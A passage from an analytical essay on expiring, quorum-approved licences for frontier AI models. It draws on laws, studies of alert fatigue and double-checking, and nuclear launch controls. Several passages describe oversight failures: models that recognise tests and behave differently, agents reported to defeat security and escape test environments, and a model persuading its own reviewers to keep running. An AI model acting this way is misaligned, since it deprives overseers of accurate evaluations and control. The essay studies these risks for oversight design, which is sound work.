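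### Fixed dates and triggering events

A review can take place on a fixed schedule or after an event that makes the old evidence unreliable. Some of these events are easier for a company to conceal than others.

| Event | Who would notice | What to examine again |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The enforcement point, because the fingerprint no longer matches | All capability and safety tests, or a shorter set for a small update |
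| New tools | The company, or a keyholder with a customer account | What the model can do with those tools |
| Sudden growth in use | The data-centre firm | Whether monitoring can keep up |
| Serious incident | The company, its staff or the victims | The fault behind the incident, and similar faults |
| Newly published attack | Outside researchers | Whether the safeguards resist it |

Only the first trigger works without a report. For the others, ending permission at once would discourage the company from reporting. A milder rule could cut the remaining licence to seven days, which leaves time for a review, and set a much heavier penalty for unreported incidents than for reported ones.

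If the company updates its model every three weeks and the keyholders review it only on a fixed 90-day schedule, four new versions could go into service between reviews. But if only events such as updates triggered a review, the keyholders might never re-examine a model that the company left unchanged, even after years of research into its weaknesses.

A series of small updates can also add up to a large change without triggering a full review. Suppose the rules require a full review when a single update makes the model at least 5% better at finding software flaws, and each update makes it 4% better. None of ten such updates would trigger a review, but together they would make the model 48% better. A scheduled review catches the combined improvement if the keyholders compare the current model with the last version they fully examined rather than a more recent one. Reactor regulators and banks'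 model reviewers also carry out reviews both on set dates and after certain events.

Illinois largely lets developers decide which updates are small. Each developer must describe in its safety framework how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. This is practical because the developer knows most about the change, but the developer also benefits from calling it minor. In a quorum system, the keyholders should approve the definition of a small update in advance. The fingerprint would still require the company to request a new licence after every update, however small, and the definition would only determine how much evidence the request needed.

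### Who bears the burden of proof

If permission expires by default, the company has to persuade a quorum that the system is fit to keep running. Otherwise, anyone who wants to stop the system has to show that it is unfit, mostly with evidence that the company controls. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) favoured putting the burden of proof on the developer by making a legal licence to deploy a model depend on regular evaluations and a demonstration that the model would behave safely.

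A company has more reason to produce clear evidence if its permission expires by default than if it continues by default. Under continuation, the company can keep operating after a vague test result, so it has little reason to pay for a clearer one. Under expiry, the same result could close the service. The disadvantage is that expiry could also close safe services, because many inconclusive results come from safe systems.

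In a hypothetical set of 100 renewals, 30 produce inconclusive evidence. The model has become dangerous in six of those 30 cases and is safe in the other 24. If permission expires when the evidence is inconclusive, the keyholders shut down 24 safe systems to stop six dangerous ones. If permission continues, all 30 keep running. With these figures, expiry is the better rule when letting one dangerous system run for another period does more than four times as much harm as stopping a safe one. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would easily meet that condition, but one that recommends films would not.

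Keyholders can also grant a shorter licence on stricter terms while the company gathers better evidence. For instance, they might allow seven days with no new customers and no tools that let the model act on its own. They would need a limit on how often they could do this, because a series of short licences would let the company keep operating as if its permission had been renewed.

The quorum rule also affects how much doubt it takes to stop a system. In the fictional renewal, the auditor wanted another week of testing, but three others signed and the model kept running. The auditor's doubt had the same effect as the laboratory's silence. If the designers want inconclusive evidence on a particular item to block renewal, they have to write that into the rule, for example by requiring the auditor's signature on the test results. That would give a veto to the auditor and to anyone who could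 pressure the auditor.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a permission that expires. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, certificates from independent assessors, called notified bodies, last at most five years for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, and at most four years for AI in the Act's own list of high-risk uses. To extend a certificate, the provider must apply and undergo a re-assessment. Before the certificate expires, however, the burden of proof is on the notified body. It must find that the system no longer meets the requirements, give reasons, and set a deadline for correction before it suspends, withdraws or restricts the certificate. The provider can appeal the decision.

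Four years is a long time between assessments for a model that changes every three weeks, but the Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under the Act as passed in 2024, providers of most systems on the high-risk list assess themselves and need no Article 44 certificate. A general-purpose chatbot does not need one either, unless someone puts it to a high-risk use.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the requirements that a certificate is supposed to confirm. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amended *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the rule on certificates, Article 44, is in the fifth. That rule therefore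 seems to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026, although the main requirements behind it do not yet apply.

A provider that fails its re-assessment will lose its certificate and can then no longer legally market a system that needs one. It could face penalties if it kept doing so. The system would keep running until the provider or an authority stopped it, because no server checks for the certificate.

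In Illinois, the penalty for failure is a fine. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

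The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law's safety-framework and reporting rules, not whether its models are safe. A developer with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and get a good report. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, but its model can keep running.

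Another part of the Illinois law sounds much more like an operating licence. From January 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew it every year, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes. But the statement mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, so renewing it confirms that the company is present but provides almost no information about the model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

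In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may check AI systems. One sets standards for independent verification organisations and the other creates a registry of AI auditors, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The state must publish its criteria for the verification organisations by 1 May 2027.

The November 2026 recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) go further. They call for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, but they are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations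 Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A bill called the Assure Act would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

California's proposals are a kill switch because the state could stop a system by emergency order. The governor's announcement does not propose a permission that would lapse if verification failed.

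### What tests cannot show

Even a complete file cannot show that a model is safe. Suppose evaluators ask a model 10,000 questions and get no dangerous answers. They can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers receive ten million answers a month, up to 3,000 of them could still be dangerous. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluators would need about three million answers with no dangerous ones.

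This calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones customers ask, and that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to draw questions from. Adding more questions doesn't help if the model can recognise a test. Evaluators could use samples of real traffic to make tests harder to recognise, but they can't safely let a model attempt a real cyberattack.

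Inspecting a model's internals might eventually answer the question more directly, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board concluded in 2025 that existing techniques could not reliably verify a model's inner workings to other parties. It added that many properties of the most advanced models are hard to verify even for the companies that built them.

The incidents of 2026 support the objection. California's executive order refers to AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Even a renewal file compiled in good faith during those months would have omitted the undetected incidents. The governor's office also counts dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms, so a renewal test can itself do harm if the evaluators don't contain it. Both documents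 argue for more regulation. They are good evidence that current checks miss serious problems, but neither gives a failure rate.

Assessors also lack an agreed standard to test against. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk AI. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the others. Johnson also notes that evaluators who audit systems for the companies that make them have conflicts of interest.

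Defenders of re-certification can accept nearly all of this, because a test can still detect change even if it cannot prove safety. Suppose a model gave 20 dangerous answers to a fixed set of 10,000 questions last month and gives 60 this month. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 18, so the keyholders have good reason to refuse renewal until the company explains the increase, even if they don't know the true rate of harm among customers. This method misses any fault present at the first certification, because later tests will show no change.

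Renewal also forces companies to disclose things they might otherwise keep to themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. California's existing law, SB 53, is meant to ease this dilemma by requiring developers to disclose their safety practices and the evidence behind them, and by giving government bodies the power to verify those disclosures. A monthly file would add to that evidence much faster than an annual audit. It would also put the company's statements on record, and Illinois already prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

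This is a convincing case for re-certification, but a more modest one than the word "certified" suggests. A licence should therefore list what the keyholders examined and what they could not check, so that nobody mistakes it for a guarantee. The threat of expiry will make companies disclose more only if keyholders are willing to refuse an incomplete file.

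## Why keyholders approve what they should refuse

A keyholder can refuse a bad file only if they notice what is wrong with it and are willing to stop a paid service over it. Researchers have measured how often programmers, doctors, nurses and baggage screeners miss things they should have caught. There are no AI keyholders to study yet, so these results must be adapted to five named people who decide once a month.

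### Too many requests

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it acts. Users accept 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence that users approve requests they should refuse, since most of the commands are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would accept nearly all of them too.

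Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command. A research firm recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

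The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them more careless than a programmer with a live database. The company also had a stake in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. But neither point explains why refusals became rarer as sessions went on, which is what one would expect from approval fatigue. Many ordinary users had gone further, with 62% having at some point switched the requests off or told the program to stop asking about a type of command, much like a keyholder who lets a program sign.

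Hospitals have a longer record of this problem. When a doctor prescribes a drug by computer, the software may warn of an allergy or a clash with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Experts who checked the overrides judged from 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate, so a high override rate can mean that the software warns too often. At the hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" warnings, but pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

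*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* covers 101,492 allergy warnings from 2023. Staff overrode 98.5% of the warnings about life-threatening reactions, nearly the same share as for other reactions (98.9%).

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the cause in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about things such as vaccines and tests. For each extra reminder per appointment, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of them were repeats for the same patient. The number of appointments made no difference, and new reminders did not lose their effect over the following months.

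A keyholder for a single model makes 12 decisions a year, so the number alone should cause little fatigue. These decisions may be more like reviewing the plans that Claude Code submits before a large task. Users reject 39% of those plans, though perhaps often as a matter of taste. Fatigue would return if the same five people served a hundred models and received 1,200 files a year. It could also return with one model if each month's file mostly repeated the last, since repetition was one thing that put clinicians off.

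### Faults that hardly ever occur

People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured it by varying how often a target appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

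Real searches can be harder still. Breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners. One explanation is that searchers give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention.

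Bad renewals may be about as rare as these targets. If one in a hundred is bad, the keyholder of a single model will see one roughly every eight years, and could serve a full term without seeing any. A keyholder who approves a bad renewal may never find out, because the harm may not come to light.

The fictional keyholders, however, have ten days with a written file rather than seconds with a picture, and they can ask questions. This ought to help, but time alone may not be enough. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that forcing searchers to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. A keyholder who doesn't open the file until day 29 gets no benefit from the other nine days.

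### Relying on the other checkers

Hospitals that require two nurses to check each dose use a form of multi-party authorisation many times a day. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested the practice with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses, who treated simulated patients while the researchers planted errors. Two of the 22 pairs in the single-check group caught an error, compared with seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked, so the second check helped but two-thirds of the pairs who used it still missed the error.

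A larger simulation trial, published in 2026, involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. One nurse alone caught 66.3% of planted errors, and two who checked separately caught 77.7%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed only 11% (0.337 × 0.337), and the pair would have caught 89%. Adding the second nurse produced about half the improvement expected from independent mistakes. Some errors are hard for everybody to catch, which may explain part of the shortfall.

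Relying on a colleague may explain more of these mistaken approvals. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they worked alone than when they knew a second nurse would check after them. Psychologists call this social loafing. For these nurses, the double check brought no significant improvement.

When two nurses double-check medication on a hospital ward, they seldom check independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse influenced the second, for example by naming the drug, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to conclude that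 double-checking lowers error rates.

AI keyholders should be more independent than nurses, because they would have more time and come from different organisations. But each of the five can still rely on the other four to catch a mistake. If the head of safety signs first, the others also begin their reviews with an expectation of what they will find. The same failure has occurred in banking, as in 2020, when three people at Citibank approved a mistaken payment.

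### How a quorum multiplies errors

Suppose each keyholder approves a bad request 30% of the time. If three keyholders must all sign and their judgements are independent, the request gets through 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. If all three rely on one misleading briefing, they make the same mistake and the request gets through 30% of the time, as if there were a single keyholder.

Under a three-of-five rule, the company can ask all five and needs only three of them to be wrong. With independent judgements, the chance is

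$$\binom{5}{3}(0.3)^3(0.7)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.3)^4(0.7)+(0.3)^5\approx 16\%$$

which is six times the chance with three required reviewers. The two spare keyholders keep the system running when colleagues are ill, but they also allow a quorum to form when two people have correctly refused. A quorum that tolerates absence therefore tolerates more bad judgement.

The third column of the table covers the case where one bad request in ten comes with a briefing that misleads every keyholder, while each keyholder's overall error rate stays at 30%. The last column covers the case where each keyholder refuses 10% of good requests.

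| Quorum | Bad request passes, independent judgements | Bad request passes, some shared briefings | Good request fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 2.7% | 11% | 27% |
| 3-of-5 | 16% | 17% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 3.1% | 11% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.24% | 10% | 41% |

Requiring four of five keyholders to sign looks like a reasonable compromise if they judge independently, but with the shared briefings, no rule can bring the risk below 10%, however many keyholders have to sign.

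Majority voting also amplifies whatever keyholders tend to do. Anthropic's testers accepted the dangerous command 86.4% of the time. If five keyholders approved bad requests at that rate, judging independently, a three-of-five rule would pass a bad request 98% of the time, so one keyholder deciding alone would be safer.

Keyholders are more likely to approve a request they should refuse if the company can keep resubmitting it. If they judge it afresh each time, a 16% chance of approval on each attempt becomes a 41% chance over three attempts. The rules should therefore require new evidence before the company can resubmit a refused request.

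### Pressure to sign

Keyholders who see a problem may still sign. This concern is based on their incentives rather than on experiments. Several of the fictional keyholders depend on the company for income, and the regulator answers to a government that may want its AI industry to grow or may use the model itself. These keyholders can tell which answer would be welcome without being threatened.

Expiry puts keyholders under a deadline. If two have signed by day 29, a doubtful third knows that hospitals will lose the service at noon the next day without another signature. The harm from refusing is immediate and everyone will know who caused it, whereas the harm from wrongly approving may take months to appear, and three people will share the blame.

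A company could exploit this by sending its file on day 28 instead of day 20. Designers can discourage the tactic by setting a deadline for the file and allowing only reduced service if it arrives late. Keyholders then have an alternative to full renewal or complete shutdown.

### Persuasion by AI

A company would probably use AI to help write its renewal file, and keyholders might question the model under review. In both cases, the keyholders would be reading arguments from a system that is very good at persuasion.

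*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human.

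The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

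The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

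These participants were members of the public with little at stake, whereas a keyholder has professional duties and evidence to check. But knowing the subject gave only modest protection. AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among less informed people and 5.4 among better informed ones. The effect of the AI conversations faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that would help little after a renewal, because a signature remains valid even if the keyholder has second thoughts.

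If much of AI's persuasiveness comes from the volume of text it produces, a page limit on the renewal file and written questions with slow replies should remove some of its advantage. These limits would not make the AI harmless, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a champion debater.

The problem is more serious when the persuader is the system under review. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem because the economic theory behind their scheme describes how people decide whether to fund public projects such as bridges, which cannot lobby for themselves. An AI agent could argue its own case or fake popular support, and the vote it influenced would then give it more computation.

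Persuading one more person can make a large difference under quadratic funding, which rewards broad support by adding the square roots of all contributions and squaring the total. Five supporters who commit 4 units each produce (5 × 2)² = 100 units of effective support. A sixth raises this to (6 × 2)² = 144, so persuading one person to commit 4 units adds 44. In a three-of-five quorum, persuading one keyholder can be decisive if two others already mean to sign.

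Chandra and colleagues call a scheme robust if shifting people's views by up to a set amount never changes the decision. They prove other properties of their design but not this one. They suggest settling liability by verified outcomes instead of opinion, and keeping the agent's operation separate from its governance, but accept that such measures only limit the problem. Unlike their large electorate, a small quorum can control its contact with the model. The auditor could put all questions to the model and keep a record, so that the model never talks privately to the people who decide its future.

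### Testing the remedies

Some evidence from medicine supports reducing the number of requests. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers hospitals that had screened out many unimportant drug warnings. Doctors accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained, which is a high rate for such systems, though the study did not compare it with the rate in an unscreened one. Even with the screening, about a third of 496 overrides sampled from the doctors who overrode warnings most often were inappropriate.

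Keyholders could likewise leave small updates to an automatic check. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands it let through, so human review added very little. Keyholders should not assume they will catch what a filter misses.

The nursing evidence supports separate briefings, since independent checks helped experienced nurses and checks with hints did not. Each keyholder could question the company alone and record a verdict before seeing anyone else's. The commitments used in threshold signing could fix each verdict without revealing it. Separate checking is slower, though. It took the nurses about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and separate reviews of an AI model could take days.

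Requiring keyholders to give written reasons looks weaker. Doctors often have to give a reason for overriding a warning, and in the study of allergy warnings the most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8%). A stock phrase like this does not show that anyone considered the danger. It might be better to require keyholders to name the most worrying result in the file and explain why it is acceptable. This is difficult to do without reading the file, although a keyholder could still ask an AI system to write the answer.

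Better evidence supports planted test cases. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 trials that always contained a T, and showed the students where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the planted trials. Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images, mainly to train and monitor staff.

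Keyholders could receive an occasional dummy file with a hidden fault. The faults would have to vary, or keyholders would learn to look only at, say, the test scores. The dummy should carry a fingerprint that matches no real model, so that signing it by mistake would not authorise any model.

The evidence for rotating keyholders is mixed. Rotation may break up friendships and shared bad habits, such as cheating on tests among American missile crews. But Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians stopped responding to new reminders as the months passed, and in the larger nursing trial only experienced nurses benefited from a second check. Rapid rotation could remove keyholders just as they became good at the job. Long terms that end at different times seem safer.

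Keyholders also need protection when they refuse. The Illinois law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it may not cover a keyholder who declines to sign without reporting anything. A contract could bar the company from dismissing a keyholder, or dropping an auditor, for a year after a refusal unless the other keyholders agree. Rewards for justified refusals might also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, though target frequency had a stronger effect.

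A threshold signature would make refusal easier still, because an angry minister or customer would not know whom to blame. But it would also hide who had approved carelessly. One compromise is to seal the record of who signed and open it only after a serious incident.

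## How nuclear weapons and reactors are controlled

Divided approval and periodic renewal both have a long history in the control of nuclear technology. Since the 1960s, the US Air Force has required several officers to take part in launching its land-based nuclear missiles, and regulators in many countries re-examine each nuclear power station about once every ten years.

A missile stays idle in its silo unless launch officers receive a valid order, which permits one act, and no service is lost if the order never comes. A hosted AI model is already running and needs approval to continue, so a hospital may lose a service if the keyholders fail to sign. A reactor is more like the model, because it is normally running when its review falls due.

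### Launching a Minuteman missile

The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, and pairs of officers control them from underground launch centres. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* and the National Park Service's *Code Safe* describe the Cold War procedure:

1. An alarm sounds and a coded message arrives over a loudspeaker. Both officers must agree that it looks genuine.
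2. They open a steel safe that has two combination locks. Each officer controls one lock, so neither can open the safe alone.
3. They take out a sealed authenticator, a packet containing a secret code, and compare it with the code in the message.
4. If the codes match, each officer takes a launch key from the safe and inserts it in a separate console.
5. The commander reads out a string of characters and the deputy repeats each one. Then they turn their keys together. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.
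6. The missiles wait for a second vote, from another launch centre or a command aircraft.

The sequence took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The modern version is similar. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, Wiese explains that the officers first enable the missile with a code, a step one of them compares to cocking a pistol. They then turn a key and three switches together to cast their centre's vote. At a demonstration that Stars and Stripes (2025) attended, this took two people, each using both hands.

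A vote from one launch centre seems to be enough to launch U.S. intercontinental ballistic missiles if no other centre objects in time, presumably so that the last surviving centre could still retaliate. An officer told Wiese, however, that "one crew can't launch by themselves." The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) set a minimum of 30 minutes on a "one-vote timer", so that other centres have time to notice a launch command from a single centre and block it. The timer would have no purpose if a single vote could never take effect.

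The rules limit this danger by requiring that at least two centres can monitor and block each missile. If only one centre could send a launch command and no other could block it, crews must lock the missile in its safe position by hand. A centre working alone must normally give up its launch codes and keep only the code that blocks a launch. However, Wiese notes that several centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

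An AI designer could use the same kind of timer for emergency extensions, so that one keyholder's signature took effect unless another objected within a few hours. But the company could block the objection, just as it could block a signed refusal. The Air Force can count on objections getting through in peacetime because it runs the cables between its own launch centres.

Missile crews must answer a prompt every six hours. If they don't reply within ten minutes, control passes to someone else, and the missiles start monitoring for commands from an aircraft. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that the missiles still need a valid launch command, so a crew's silence can't launch them. Some readers had mistaken this arrangement for an automatic trigger.

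### Coded locks on the weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon so that nobody can arm it without the code. The United States developed these links because it had placed weapons at allied bases in Europe. Around 1960, inspectors from Congress saw aircraft carrying live nuclear weapons on German and Turkish runways, with foreign pilots in the cockpits and a single young American sentry on guard. They asked the sentry at the German base what he would do if the pilot took off without permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

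Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was responsible for the inspection, recommended electronic locks. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to install the locks, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to fitting the locks to all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands in Europe, whether American or allied forces held them.

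Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible aims for a lock, in increasing order of difficulty: stopping one deranged person, satisfying the legal requirement for American control, preventing unauthorised use by troops in a crisis, and making a weapon useless to a group or country that seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged person and would discourage unauthorised use by troops. Making a seized weapon useless would require it to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

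Wiesner also pointed out that commanders could keep the code at any level, even with the officer guarding the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready to fire as one without a lock. This reassured generals who feared delay, but it also meant that a working link could add very little control.

Wiesner estimated that installation would finish by August 1964. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that many short-range weapons still had no links, and fitting them took another two years. Later links disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to break in, and the weapon then has to go back to the factory. The sealed enclosures that Petrie and colleagues propose for AI chips work on the same principle.

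### The dispute over eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the missiles' unlock code to 00000000 because it worried more about delay than about an unauthorised launch. When a congressional committee later asked whether this was true, the military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

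Blair (2015) answered by quoting the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the eight code switches on the enabling panel were normally set to zero. The launch checklist in that edition included a step for turning the switch that enabled the missiles but none for entering a different code, which the 1978 edition did include.

In 1977, according to a declassified Air Force history, the service removed the enabling code from its launch centres and arranged to send it to crews inside the launch order. It wanted to let one of the two officers sleep on duty, so it had to make sure that the other could not launch alone.

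These documents strongly support Blair's main point that, until 1977, crews needed no outside code to enable their missiles. The military's denial could still be literally true if it regarded the zeros as a resting position rather than a code, or if it meant that no crew had ever enabled a missile for war.

Blair's critics have a better case when they argue that the Minuteman code was never a permissive action link. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, makes this argument on the grounds that the code controlled the missile and not the warhead, so it would not have protected a warhead that someone had removed. Bellovin adds that Kennedy's links were meant to keep weapons from allies and invaders, and had nothing to do with American launch officers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) is consistent with this, since it postponed any decision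 about Minuteman until a feasibility report was ready, more than a year after Kennedy's order.

An AI company could create the same weakness by keeping a validly signed licence with no end date. Its servers would not start without a licence, and an inspector who tested only that would pass them. A better test is for the outside keyholders to send nothing and see whether the servers stop.

### The decision that two-person control leaves alone

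All these precautions govern how the military carries out an order, but the president alone decides whether to give one. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 policy. The president can ask for advice, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) explains that neither military advisers nor Congress needs to agree, and that the advisers must then pass on the order. The Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a command network of perhaps 250 separate systems, all of which support the president's authority.

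In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering, who was training as a Minuteman missile officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch "came from a sane president". The Air Force took him off the course. When he could not get a satisfactory answer, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. At the hearing, it argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did, "because I am a human being". He left the Air Force in 1975.

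General Russell Dougherty later claimed that Hering had attached conditions to obeying a launch order. Hering denied this. He said he had always been willing to turn the keys, but had assumed there was some check on the president and wanted to know what it was. His question was a good one on either account, because the procedure only tests whether an order is genuine and would not stop a genuine order from a deranged president.

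Defenders of sole authority argue that an enemy missile can arrive in about 30 minutes, which leaves no time for a vote, and that an enemy might be more willing to attack if a committee could block retaliation. This argument is much weaker when the United States would use nuclear weapons first, because there is usually more time to decide. Slovic and McDermott (2026) raised the issue again during the war in Iran in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, arguing that President Trump shows many psychological traits that could lead him to use nuclear weapons unwisely. The officials they appeal to would have to persuade the president or disobey him, because he does not need their consent.

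An AI company could accidentally reproduce this arrangement if its keyholders only had to confirm that a request really came from the chief executive. The company should therefore state in their written duties that they must judge whether the system ought to run, and that refusing is part of the job.

### Renewing trust in people and codes

Everyone with access to American nuclear weapons must belong to the Personnel Reliability Program, which checks people's health, conduct and private lives for as long as they do the work. A supervisor can suspend someone temporarily, for instance during a family crisis. Official policy states that this is not a punishment, which makes it easier to report a problem early. AI keyholders would benefit from a similar rule that let them step aside without disgrace if they were ill, in debt or negotiating for a job with the company.

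The programme's idea of reliability would not suit AI keyholders, though. Wiese explains that the programme screens out both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered, but an AI keyholder who sometimes refuses may be the most reliable of the five.

Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota replace the launch codes every year, which can take up to 20 hours at a site, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. U.S. Air Force rules also require two people to inspect the seals on launch equipment at every crew change, or every 24 hours if the crew has not changed.

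People still break the rules. One officer is allowed to sleep on duty, but both must be awake when the centre's blast door is unsecured. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that in 2013, crews at two bases left the door open while one officer slept. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. The list includes equipment faults, so most of the incidents probably had little to do with a possible launch, but some were deliberate violations.

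### Cheating at Malmstrom

The best-known failure of these periodic checks became public in January 2014. Launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took monthly knowledge tests, and investigators looking into drug use found that officers had been sharing the answers, some by text message. The Air Force suspended 92 officers from launch duty, about half of the base's launch crews.

The official investigation, which reported that March, found that most had not needed the answers to pass. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to compare officers for promotion, so anything below 100% could damage a career. The regular proof of competence failed as a safeguard because results stayed excellent while commanders could learn less and less from them about what their crews knew. The Air Force later changed the tests to pass or fail.

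Two-person control did not prevent the cheating, because both members of a crew faced the same pressure and colleagues who knew kept quiet. An AI company's safety tests could fail in a similar way if the company accepted only perfect scores and its staff could see the questions in advance. Keyholders should be suspicious of a file in which every score is perfect.

### The armed missiles from Minot

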